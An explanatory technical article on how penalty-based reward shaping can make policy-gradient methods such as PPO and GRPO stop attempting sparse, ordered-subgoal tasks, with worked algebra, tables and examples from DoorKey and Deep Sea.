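# How penalty-based reward shaping can stop policy-gradient learning in sparse, ordered tasks, and when the failure can be predicted

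## What is a sparse, ordered task, and how does a policy-gradient method learn one?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to events in the agent's environment, and in many tasks it is zero nearly everywhere. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, uses the term sparse reward for such tasks, where the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches a goal it did not know about.

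In some sparse tasks, called ordered-subgoal tasks, the agent gets a reward only after reaching several subgoals in a fixed order. One example is DoorKey, a small grid world that researchers often use as a test, where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door with it and then walk to a green square. According to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent gets a reward only for reaching the square, not for picking up the key or opening the door. An agent acting at random rarely gets that far. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that the pick-up action has an effect only in the very few states where the agent stands correctly in front of the key, and that the door-opening action has an effect in a single state.

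Designers often add penalties to such tasks to make the agent more careful, for instance by penalizing a mistake that ends the attempt early. Sometimes the agent instead stops attempting the task before it has succeeded even once, because not attempting is the surest way to avoid the penalty. This outcome, the inaction trap, looks much like the ordinary slowness of learning from a sparse reward, and telling the two apart requires some definitions and a little algebra.

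### The basic terms and a running illustration

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (in DoorKey, roughly, where it stands, which way it faces and what it can see) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. An episode repeats this loop from a starting state until the agent succeeds, makes a fatal mistake or reaches a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode, usually discounted so that a reward arriving t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number at or a little below 1. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means changing those probabilities to increase the expected return.

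The running example is an invented task. At the start of an episode, the agent either waits, which returns 0, or tries. If it tries, it must reach three subgoals in order, such as the key, the door and the goal. It reaches each one with probability q, provided it reached the one before. Missing a subgoal ends the episode. Completing all three gives a reward of 1, and there is no discounting.

If q = 0.2, an untrained agent's starting success rate, the probability that it completes the whole task in one attempt, is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 800 fail at the first subgoal, 160 at the second and 32 at the third, and 8 succeed. The chance of no success in n attempts is 0.992^n, so the agent needs about 373 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If it attempts the task in only half of its episodes, it needs about 750 episodes.

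The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its current policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state. In the illustration, an agent that tries half the time has a starting value of 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.004. The expected return is 0.008 for trying and 0 for waiting, so their advantages are +0.004 and −0.004. The agent does not know these numbers and has to estimate them from episodes. To do this, a method subtracts a reference level, called the baseline, from the return. When a neural network learns to estimate the value and its estimate is used as the baseline, the network is called the critic.

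### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. The policy depends on adjustable parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, and the method estimates in which direction a small change of θ would raise the expected return. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form of the estimate:

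g = average over t of [ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, Aₜ is the estimated advantage, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes action aₜ more probable in state sₜ. The update makes each action the agent took more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse, in proportion to the difference. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value, as Murphy shows, so nearly every practical method uses one.

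The formula uses only actions that the agent took, so an outcome that never occurs in the data contributes nothing. It also compares each action's result with a reference level, so an action that achieved nothing still gains probability if its result was above that level.

In the illustration, a single parameter θ sets the probability of trying, x, through the logistic function x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected return is x·q³, and its derivative with respect to θ is x(1 − x)·q³. At x = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the derivative is 0.25 × 0.008 = 0.002. This is tiny but positive, so on average, gradient updates make trying more likely.

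Many implementations add an entropy bonus to keep the agent from settling on one action too early. This bonus is a small term in the objective that grows with the randomness of the policy. In the illustration it is largest at x = 0.5, so it pulls the agent towards trying half the time, whatever the rewards have been.

### How PPO and GRPO compute the advantage

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, uses a critic to supply its baseline. For each step it computes δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where V is the critic's estimate of a state's value. This is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the previous one. The advantage is a sum of δ over the current and following steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ each step. A low λ makes the advantage depend more on the critic's estimates, and a high λ makes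 it depend more on the rewards received. PPO then makes several passes over the same batch of data. To keep the policy close to the one that collected the batch, it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio, typically 20%. Across seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. Clipping limits how far a batch can move the policy, but it doesn't change the sign of the advantage.

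Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes it for language models that answer mathematics questions. The model produces a group of answers to one question (64 in that paper), and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A separate term in the loss, the KL term, keeps the policy close to a reference model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Suppose eight tries in the illustration form a group and one succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the one success gets a large advantage, about +2.6, while each failure gets about −0.4.

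Before the first success, both methods have little to learn from. PPO's critic has been trained only on zero rewards. According to *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026), a poorly calibrated critic early in training assigns nearly uniform values, and under sparse reward most advantages are near zero or very noisy. In GRPO, if all attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is exactly zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that loss curves and accuracy can look stable while this happens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the working rule that GRPO learns only from groups whose attempts receive different rewards.

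If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all attempts in a group of size G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.008, that is 94% of groups of eight and 60% of groups of 64. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses the same reasoning to derive the success rate below which most groups carry no reward gradient, which is roughly 8% for groups of eight and 1% for groups of 64. The illustration's success rate of 0.8% is below both. The KL term still acts in such groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined GRPO on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The KL term dominated the update, so training mostly held the policy in place.

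### Why a reward at the end gives almost no gradient

More fundamentally, learning starts slowly because the success probability is a product. Suppose each subgoal in the illustration has its own skill parameter, so that training can improve the three probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ separately. The derivative of the expected return with respect to the i-th skill parameter (again on a logistic curve) is x(1 − qᵢ)·q₁q₂q₃. Every one of these derivatives contains the whole product, even the one for the first subgoal, because getting better at picking up keys raises the return only in the 4% of cases in which the agent also succeeds at the door and the goal. The derivative is 0.0032 with three subgoals and about 0.00000004 with ten subgoals at the same q.

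*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) proves a general version of this for a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each, where the only reward is at the far end. The result covers any policy that gives the right action a probability below 1/4 in every state. Such a policy is a plausible starting point, because choosing uniformly among the four actions gives each a probability of exactly 1/4. The gradient of the expected return is then at most (1/3)^(H/4), so it shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. So do many of the higher derivatives, which rules out methods that use the curvature to escape. A learner that stops when the gradient is small would therefore stop at the start, even though its policy is far from optimal.

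The bound applies to exact gradients, as if the learner could average over infinitely many episodes. Real samples make the problem worse: Agarwal and colleagues note that under random exploration the sampled gradient on such a chain will be 0, because the agent almost never reaches the end. The theorem's constants are loose, however. As stated, it bounds the first derivative only for chains of several hundred states, so it describes how the difficulty scales but doesn't predict how hard a task with three subgoals will be. It also doesn't show that the chain is hard for every method. Algorithms that track which states the agent has visited and direct it to the others solve the chain in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its length.

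*MADE* (2021) compares the plain policy-gradient method with several regularised versions on the same chain, and cites proofs that two kinds of entropy regularisation converge at a rate of e^(−t), where t is the number of updates. Keeping the policy random evidently helps when the gradient is small but correct.

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) shows where this starts to cause problems in practice. In one experiment, a small transformer had to output a sequence of tokens, each with two possible values, and earned a reward only if the whole sequence was right. Random guessing gets a seven-token sequence right once in 128 attempts (0.8%, almost exactly the rate in the running illustration) and a ten-token sequence right once in 1,024. The table gives the share of sequences that still contained a mistake after training. GRPO drew eight attempts per prompt, and PPO drew one.

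| Sequence length | Chance of guessing right | Error with PPO | Error with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.78% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.39% | 26.3% | 27.6% |
| 9 | 0.20% | 90.6% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 0.10% | over 95% | 50.4% |

Both methods thus learned most of the task despite a starting success rate near 0.8%. With three more tokens, PPO learned nothing and GRPO was wrong half the time. The exact point at which learning fails surely depends on the batch size and the length of training, and a token sequence is much simpler than a grid world with a key in it. Still, the result suggests that sparse reward alone does not make a three-subgoal task hopeless. Kaddour also offers a partial explanation for the decline. In an analysis of one-step problems with a single right answer, GRPO gives each problem a weight of √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the current probability of success. The weight is about 0.09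 at p = 0.008, compared with 1 for a problem that the policy already solves half the time, so GRPO makes the smallest updates on hard problems, even though they need the largest.

### Reward shaping and three kinds of penalty

Designers usually add terms to a sparse reward to guide learning, which is called reward shaping. In Murphy's notation, the agent learns from r′ = r + F, where r is the original reward and F is the designer's addition. In general, F can change which policy is best. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent receives a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

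A penalty is a shaping term with a negative sign, and designers charge it in one of three ways:

- A per-step penalty costs a small amount at every time step, usually to encourage speed. At 0.01 per step, an episode of 100 steps costs 1, as much as a success in the illustration earns.
- A per-event penalty costs something each time a particular thing happens, such as a collision or an invalid action. *Online Optimization of Curriculum Learning Schedules using Evolutionary Optimization* (2024) lists negative rewards for incorrect actions among the features of MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds to which DoorKey belongs.
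- A termination penalty falls due once, when the episode ends. If it applies to episodes that end before the task is complete, usually because of a mistake, it is an early-termination penalty.

A task can include time pressure without a penalty in this sense. In DoorKey, the reward for a success after t steps is 1 − 0.9·t/t_max, where t_max is the time limit, so a success at half the time limit earns 0.55. A slower success earns less, but a failure still earns exactly 0, the same as standing still.

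### No signal and a wrong signal

In the running illustration, an agent has about a 45% chance of making 100 tries without a success. If this happens and the task reward is the only reward, every episode has returned 0, whether the agent tried or waited, so the data favour neither action. Noise in the critic may shift the policy a little, and an entropy bonus will pull it back towards an even split, but nothing systematically pushes it away from trying. The true gradient is small and points in the right direction, but the agent needs a success to detect it. More episodes, larger groups or a good exploration method can each produce a success.

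If we add a penalty for each miss, the waits still return 0 but all 100 tries return less than 0, so a policy-gradient method lowers the probability of trying. This signal is strong because nearly every try produces it, starting with the first batch, but it is wrong for the task. More data of the same kind makes the problem worse, because each update leaves fewer tries in the next batch and so fewer chances of the success that could correct the estimate.

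Vanishing gradients explain only why learning starts slowly. The proof by Agarwal and colleagues assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so their chain has no penalty, and its gradient is small but never pushes the policy away from the task. A sparse reward alone and a harmful penalty can both produce a success rate of zero, but an engineer can tell them apart by plotting the share of episodes with a real attempt and the average return. Under a sparse reward alone, that share stays roughly where it began and the average return stays at 0. Under a harmful penalty, the attempts disappear while the average return rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress.

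## How does a penalty teach the agent to stop trying?

Suppose the designer of the running example adds an early-termination penalty c, so that every miss now costs c. Waiting still returns 0, because an agent that waits reaches the time limit without making a mistake. A try earns 1 with probability p, the starting success rate, and costs c otherwise. The expected return of trying, v, is therefore

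v = p − (1 − p)c

With p = 0.008 and c = 0.1, v is 0.008 − 0.0992 = −0.0912, compared with +0.008 without the penalty. A penalty one-tenth the size of the success reward has flipped the sign of v and made its magnitude about eleven times larger. Over 1,000 tries, the 8 successes add 8 to the total reward and the 992 misses subtract 99.2.

The larger signal is also much easier to detect. Without the penalty, an agent has a 45% chance of learning nothing from 100 tries. With the penalty, the average return over 100 tries is positive only if at least ten succeed, which happens in about one in 100 million batches. Practically every update therefore makes trying less likely, even when the batch contains a success or two.

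### How good the agent must be before trying pays

Rearranging the formula shows that v is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). For c = 0.1 this threshold is 0.091, or one success in eleven tries, but the untrained agent succeeds once in 125. With n subgoals, p = qⁿ, where q is the probability of success at each subgoal, so q must be greater than (c/(1 + c))^(1/n). The table gives this threshold for three penalties, with a reward of 1 for success in each case.

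| Penalty c | Success rate needed | q needed with 3 subgoals | q needed with 6 subgoals | q needed with 10 subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

An agent with q = 0.2 falls short everywhere in this table, though only narrowly in the top-left cell. The penalty must be below p/(1 − p), the odds of success, for v to be positive. For q = 0.2, this limit is 0.0081 with three subgoals and 0.000064 with six. A penalty of a tenth or a hundredth of the reward is therefore too large in both cases, even though a designer comparing it only with the reward might judge it small.

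Whether the penalty teaches the agent to stop depends on how many subgoals remain. Suppose the agent could also stop safely between subgoals. After the first one, it needs two more successes, and the expected return from continuing is 0.04 − 0.96 × 0.1 = −0.056. After the second, it is 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.12. The signal wrongly favors stopping at the first two subgoals and favors continuing only at the last, which an untrained agent reaches in only 4% of its tries.

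### A race between willingness and skill

The logistic policy in the running example is the two-action case of a softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for a problem with a single decision: the derivative for each action's score is the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. For trying, this is x(v − xv), or

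x(1 − x)v

At x = 0.5 the gradient is now −0.0228, where it was +0.002 without the penalty.

Willingness x falls more and more slowly because of the factor x(1 − x). Each update changes θ by x(1 − x)v (for a learning rate of 1), and x changes by about x(1 − x) times the change in θ. When x is small, it loses about |v|x² per update, so after t updates it is roughly 1/(|v|t). If p stays at 0.008, x falls from 50% to 10% in about 150 updates, to 1% in about 1,200 and to 0.1% in about 11,000. This agrees with a general result by Mei and colleagues, who prove that with exact gradients the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and no faster. Willingness can fall more quickly under methods that rescale advantages, such as GRPO.

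In principle, then, the agent never stops trying completely, and p can rise above 0.008 as the agent gets better at the subgoals. The derivative of the expected return with respect to the i-th skill parameter is x(1 + c)(1 − qᵢ)·q₁q₂q₃. The penalty increases this derivative slightly, by the factor 1 + c, because a more skilful agent misses less often. But the derivative also contains x, because the agent practises only when it tries. At the start, the skill derivative is 0.0035, while the gradient on willingness is −0.0228, more than six times as large in magnitude. The agent therefore learns the task only if q reaches the threshold before x gets so low that the agent hardly practises at all.

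The outcome can be calculated if gradients are exact and all parameters have the same learning rate. In every case below, q starts at 0.2 and x at 0.5. The last column shows how rare tries become before q crosses the threshold and x starts to rise again.

| Subgoals | Penalty c | Frequency of tries at the lowest point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 1 episode in 4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 episode in 45 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 episode in 13,000 |
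| 4 | 0.1 | 1 episode in 6 billion |

In the second case, the agent reaches its lowest point after roughly 1,000 updates and then recovers. Doubling the penalty makes tries so rare that most batches would contain none, and adding a fourth subgoal makes recovery impossible in practice. A negative v at the start is therefore a warning sign, but an agent slightly below the threshold may still recover after a long dip, while one far below it will not.

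The calculation leaves out several things that matter in real training. Batches are finite, so an agent at the lowest point of the second case makes only two or three tries per 100 episodes, and its learning depends heavily on luck. A neural network also uses the same parameters for trying and for the skills, so a change in one can disturb the other. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies a related problem without penalties. A reinforcement-learning agent controls which data it sees next, so what it has already learned affects what it can learn afterwards. The paper shows that with a shared network this can produce a series of plateaus, where the agent learns one thing at a time even when learning several in parallel would be better. Adding a penalty also pushes the agent to try less often during such a plateau.

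### The objective still favours completing the task

An agent with q = 1 never misses, so it never incurs the penalty. Its return is 1 if it tries and 0 if it waits, whatever c is. The best policy is therefore the same with and without the penalty. A designer who checks only whether completing the task still gives the highest return under the shaped reward will find nothing wrong. But the penalty changes how the returns of policies close to the untrained one compare, and the gradient depends only on those returns.

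The exception is a task in which even the best policy often fails, for instance because the environment is partly random. If the best reachable success rate is 40% and c = 1, trying is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so an agent that waits has correctly maximised the reward it was given. Better exploration won't help in this case; the designer has to change the objective.

Even when the objective is right, a gradient method may spend a long time on a suboptimal policy, and a small change in the starting point can determine whether it does. In one example from Mei and colleagues, a learner with exact gradients chooses among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If it starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, respectively, it is close to the best policy after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it first settles on the action worth 0.9 and needs more than 7,000 updates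 to leave it.

Mei and colleagues prove that the learner always reaches the best policy eventually, but for tasks with more than one state they assume that training episodes can start in any state. This assumption fails when the agent always begins at the start of the task. It can then reach the later subgoals only by taking the actions that the penalty discourages.

### What the failure requires

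The inaction trap requires three conditions: the penalty falls on exploratory actions, the agent can reach a penalty-free state, and success is rare. A penalty-free state is one where the agent can remain until the time limit without incurring a penalty, such as waiting in the running example. Changing any one of these conditions can restore the correct sign.

The threshold explains why the rarity of success matters. With q = 0.5 and three subgoals, p is 0.125, and v = 0.125 − 0.0875 = +0.0375. The penalty still reduces the value of trying, but because v is positive, each update now makes trying more likely.

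To remove the penalty-free state, the designer can charge c for every episode that ends without a success, including those in which the agent waited. Waiting then returns −c, and the advantage of trying over waiting is

p − (1 − p)c + c = p(1 + c)

This is 0.0088 in the example, slightly more than the 0.008 of the original task, so the penalty that caused the failure is now harmless. The agent receives the same penalty whether it tries and fails or doesn't try at all. The signal is still tiny, though, and the agent needs a success to detect it.

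A penalty applied to every episode, including successful ones, doesn't change the expected update. If the penalty is k, trying returns p − k on average and waiting returns −k. The policy's average return is xp − k. Subtracting this baseline gives advantages of (1 − x)p for trying and −xp for waiting, neither of which depends on k. In GRPO, the penalty cancels exactly within each group because it lowers every reward and the group's mean by the same amount. If every attempt in the group fails, all advantages therefore remain zero, which *Explorer-Zero* (2026) calls reward collapse. In PPO, the critic first has to learn the penalty, so the early advantages are too low for all actions alike. This adds noise but, on average, doesn't favour one action over another.

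The penalty no longer cancels out when only some episodes incur it. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight episodes, the agent waits in four and tries and misses in the other four. The rewards are 0 for waiting and −c for missing, so the mean is −c/2 and the standard deviation is c/2. Each wait gets an advantage of +1 and each try gets −1, however small c is. Without the penalty, all eight advantages would have been 0. A per-step penalty can also fail to cancel, because episodes of different lengths incur different totals.

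The last factor is what the agent is penalized for. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a penalty improved exploration. Two PPO agents, trained from the same language model, had to find a target object by going to places, opening things and examining them. The only difference was that one agent received a penalty of 1/40 of the success reward for violations, which seem to be actions that the environment does not allow. This agent quickly stopped repeating the same observations and explored substantially more of the environment, and after the first 50 training steps its success rate was also higher. Disallowed actions achieve nothing, and repeating them reveals nothing new, so discouraging them leaves more time for useful actions. In the running example, by contrast, the agent must risk the penalty three times to complete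 the task.

### Deep Sea

A task called Deep Sea contains all three ingredients. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* to show why an agent sometimes has to explore over many steps to learn anything. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid. At every step it drops one row and moves either left or right. A chest lies in the bottom right corner, and the agent reaches it only by moving right every time. Each move to the right along this diagonal carries a penalty of 0.01/N, while moving left carries no penalty. The action that moves the agent right varies from square to square, so the agent cannot succeed by repeating one action.

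If the chest contains treasure, reaching it gives a reward of 1. The penalties along the way total 0.01, so the best return is 0.99. But a policy that chooses actions at random reaches the chest with probability 1/2^N, which for N = 50 is about once in 10¹⁵ episodes.

The sign calculation from the running example also applies here. Under a random policy, a first move to the right raises the chance of reaching the treasure to 1/2^(N−1). It also adds an expected penalty of about 0.02/N, half for the move itself and half for the further moves to the right that are likely to follow. Up to N = 9, the gain is larger than the penalty. At N = 10, the penalty is slightly larger, so the sign flips. At N = 20, the penalty is about 500 times the gain. As with subgoals, the benefit of the correct action shrinks exponentially with the length of the task, while the penalty shrinks only in proportion to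 1/N.

In the original version, the chest is equally likely to contain a bomb that costs 1, and the agent doesn't know which until it gets there. Osband and colleagues compare how long different ways of exploring take:

- An agent that always acts on its best current estimate never reaches the chest. It values the chest at 0, the average of treasure and bomb, and the journey costs something.
- An agent that adds random variation to its best estimate needs on the order of 2^N episodes.
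- An agent that explores only for immediate information also never gets there. Once it knows which action means "right" in the first square, moving right has a cost and no immediate benefit.
- An agent that assumes there is treasure until it learns otherwise needs at most N episodes.

These results are theoretical and apply to agents that plan with estimated values. In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) tested a policy-gradient method, the actor-critic algorithm A2C, on the task. They also tested DQN, which learns action values with a neural network, and Bootstrapped DQN, a variant designed for exploration. Each algorithm ran for 10,000 episodes on each of a series of grids from N = 10 to N = 50, and only Bootstrapped DQN coped with the larger ones. In this version, every move to the right costs 0.01/N. For a random policy, the sign of the learning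 signal flips at N = 12, so the signal was wrong on every grid except the smallest.

Osband and colleagues give two reasons the task is hard. Following the small rewards leads away from the best policy, and random actions almost never find the treasure. Their experiment doesn't separate the two. On the larger grids, A2C would probably have failed even without a penalty for moving right, because 10,000 episodes are far too few to find the treasure by chance. Deep Sea is therefore good evidence that undirected exploration fails on tasks of this kind, but the learning curves don't show how much of the failure the penalty causes. The sign calculation is a better argument about the penalty's role.

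### Does an entropy bonus prevent the failure?

An obvious objection is that the entropy bonus in most implementations of PPO should keep the agent trying. And the bonus does stop x from falling to zero. Mei and colleagues show that for a single decision and a bonus of strength τ, the best policy is a softmax of the rewards divided by τ. In the running example, this means

x = 1/(1 + e^(−v/τ))

With v = −0.0912 and τ = 0.1, the agent still tries in 29% of episodes and succeeds about once in 440 episodes, so it gets plenty of practice. With τ = 0.01, it tries once in about 9,100 episodes and succeeds once in about 1.1 million. Entropy regularisation can speed up convergence, but that doesn't help here because the agent converges to a policy that mostly waits.

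A strong enough bonus can keep the agent trying, but the strength it needs grows with the penalty. Keeping x at 10% takes a τ of about 0.04 for c = 0.1 and about 0.45 for c = 1, nearly half the reward for a success. A bonus of that size also makes the agent's actions during a try more random, which slows the learning that would make trying worthwhile. Suppose q = 0.2 comes from choosing at random among five actions, one of which is right. While the agent is still bad at the later subgoals, choosing the right action at the first one raises its expected return by only 0.2² × 1.1 = 0.044. The best policy chooses that action 95% of the time with τ = 0.01, but only 28% of the time with τ = 0.1.

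The objection's second weakness is that an agent can act randomly without trying. The running example has only one way of waiting, but in a grid world the agent can wander around a safe area in many ways, each of which adds entropy. With nine equally safe ways of waiting, the softmax formula gives x = 4% for τ = 0.1, down from 29% with one.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, observed this in a maze with a hidden path and a small penalty for stepping off it. Their PPO agents, which had an entropy bonus of 0.008, stopped attempting the maze. The agents' policies remained highly random, but they moved only among squares they had already found to be safe. This is direct evidence that an ordinary entropy bonus can fail to keep an agent trying, although Malegaonkar and colleagues report only this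 one strength for the maze, and a much larger bonus might have had a different effect.

It also means that high entropy does not prove that an agent is still exploring the task. Entropy does sometimes collapse when success is out of reach. In a language-model training run with a binary reward, described in *What Broke & Why*, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 within 30 steps, while the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens. The guide attributes the collapse to the lack of reachable successes together with the type of clipping used. An engineer monitoring only entropy would notice that failure but miss the one in the maze.

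Both weaknesses arise because an entropy bonus rewards randomness regardless of what the agent already knows. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) illustrates this with a choice among N actions. One action always gives a reward of 1, and most of the others give slightly less. The remaining action always gives the same reward, which is equally likely to be +2 or −2, so trying it once would reveal which. But its expected value is 0, so a softmax over expected values rarely selects it, and does so even less often as the number of actions grows.

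O'Donoghue and colleagues also ran Deep Sea with two methods that choose actions by a softmax. Soft Q-learning, which uses entropy regularisation, failed to scale to large grids with either a table of values or a neural network. K-learning did scale, and it differs only in that it adjusts the amount of randomness on a schedule and adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely taken. Neither is a policy-gradient method, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about PPO. But Mei and colleagues make the same criticism of entropy bonuses in policy-gradient methods, which is that the exploration they encourage does not depend on how uncertain the agent is.

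## Why do penalties linked to the end of an episode go wrong in two opposite ways?

In the running example, waiting has so far carried no penalty. Many designers also add a small penalty for every step to make the agent hurry, so waiting until the time limit adds up to a large one. This removes the penalty-free state, but the agent may still not attempt the task, because it can now reduce its total penalty by making the mistake that ends the episode. Endless waiting and deliberate failure seem like opposite problems, but both depend on how reinforcement learning values the end of an episode.

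### The value of a finished episode

By convention, a terminal state has a value of zero, because no rewards follow it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where the reward is 0 at every step.

Ending an episode, which gives a future return of zero, is better than continuing only if the agent expects a negative return from the remaining steps. Suppose it expects a penalty of 0.01 on each of 50 remaining steps. Its current state is then worth −0.5, so ending the episode immediately gains 0.5. If each step instead gave a reward of 0.01, ending the episode would lose 0.5. The resulting preference for ending or prolonging episodes is called termination bias. It comes from the sign of the per-step reward, regardless of the task.

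In PPO, the bias comes from δ, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one. At a terminal state the next value is 0, so δ = r − V(s). If V(s) is −0.5 and the agent makes a fatal mistake with a penalty of 0.1, plus a step penalty of 0.01, δ is −0.11 + 0.5 = +0.39. PPO therefore tends to make the mistake more likely, even though it was penalized.

The same convention is why a per-step charge doesn't cancel out when episodes differ in length: the absorbing state doesn't incur it.

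### Failing fast in the running example

Suppose an episode lasts at most 100 steps, each subgoal takes 10 steps whether the agent reaches it or misses it, and every step carries a penalty of 0.01. A miss still ends the episode and adds a penalty of c = 0.1. An agent that tries to reach each subgoal always takes the first 10 steps, takes the next 10 with probability 0.2, and takes the last 10 with probability 0.04, for an average of 12.4 steps. Its expected return with both penalties is 0.008 − 0.0992 − 0.124 = −0.215.

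| Behaviour | Average steps | Charge for early termination only | Charge per step only | Both charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the time limit | 100 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Miss the first subgoal on purpose | 10 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Attempt the task honestly | 12.4 | −0.091 | −0.116 | −0.215 |

For an agent this unskilled, trying to complete the task is never the best choice under these penalties. Waiting is best if only early termination is penalized, and failing on purpose is best if each step is penalized, whether or not early termination is too.

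The agent doesn't need a separate action for failing on purpose, because it can unlearn the first subgoal. With both penalties, an agent that has just missed the first subgoal has a return of −0.1 from there on. An agent that has just reached it has an expected return of −0.176, because it will be penalized for at least 10 more steps and will probably miss the second subgoal anyway. Picking up the key therefore leads to a lower expected return than missing it, so a policy-gradient method makes the actions that led to the key less likely. With the early-termination penalty alone, getting better at a subgoal always raised the expected return. With both penalties, getting better at the first subgoal raises it only once q exceeds about 0.35.

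This failure is easy to miss early in training. If the agent starts by waiting, failing and trying equally often, its average return is −0.47, so failing and trying both have large positive advantages (+0.27 and +0.26). The agent stops waiting first and attempts the task more often than before. The gap of 0.015 between failing and trying takes effect more slowly, which gives the agent some time to practise.

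Raising c, the penalty for misses, doesn't solve the problem. With a step penalty of 0.01, an honest attempt beats deliberate failure only if c exceeds 2, but waiting beats an honest attempt once c exceeds about 0.89. Lowering the step penalty works better. With c = 0.1, an honest attempt beats both alternatives if the step penalty is between about 0.0010 and 0.0037, because the two biases then roughly cancel. But with a fourth subgoal, no step penalty achieves this, so a designer can't rely on finding one that works in a longer task.

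A positive reward per step causes the opposite problem, because waiting can give a higher return than attempting the task. With a bonus of 0.01 per step and no other shaping, waiting returns 1.0 and attempting the task returns 0.132. An agent that never misses still does better by completing the task, since the bonuses from 30 steps plus the reward for success total 1.3. Above a bonus of about 0.014, even this agent gets a higher return by waiting.

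### Termination and truncation

An episode can also end because the clock runs out. This is a termination if the time limit belongs to the task, so that nothing of value can follow. It is a truncation if the trainer merely stops collecting data from a task that could have continued. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show that confusing the two changes the values the agent learns. For a task without a time limit of its own, they give the critic this target:

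- after a true termination: r
- after any other step, including one that reaches the trainer's time limit: r + γV(s′)

Bootstrapping means using the estimate V(s′) in place of rewards not yet received. A common mistake is to skip it when an episode reaches a time limit, as if the task itself had ended.

Suppose an agent in the running example always waits, receives a penalty of 0.01 per step, and discounts with γ = 0.99. If it could wait forever, waiting would be worth −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1. Now suppose the program treats the 100-step limit as a termination, and the agent can't observe the time step. One waiting step in 100 then appears to lead to a state worth 0. A critic that learns from one step at a time settles at the solution of v = −0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × v, which is about −0.50. Waiting therefore looks about half as bad as it should, only because the program treats the time limit as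 a termination.

If the time limit is part of the task, bootstrapping at the limit is wrong, and Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the remaining time to the agent's observations. Without it, two states that look identical can have very different values, and the critic can only learn an average.

The opposite mistake is to treat a fatal error as a truncation. The critic then uses its value estimate for the fatal state, but the agent never acts from that state, so no data can correct the estimate directly. As a result, the critic may give the fatal state about the same value as neighbouring states.

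Pardo and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a small grid world with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move costs 1, staying in place is free, and an episode lasts at most three steps. They trained three agents with Q-learning, which learns a value for each action:

- An agent that saw the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it in time and otherwise stayed put.
- An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit headed for the more valuable goal, as it should in a task without a limit.
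- An agent that treated the limit as a termination but couldn't see the clock always went for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there.

All three received the same rewards. Whether staying put was a good policy depended on what the time limit meant.

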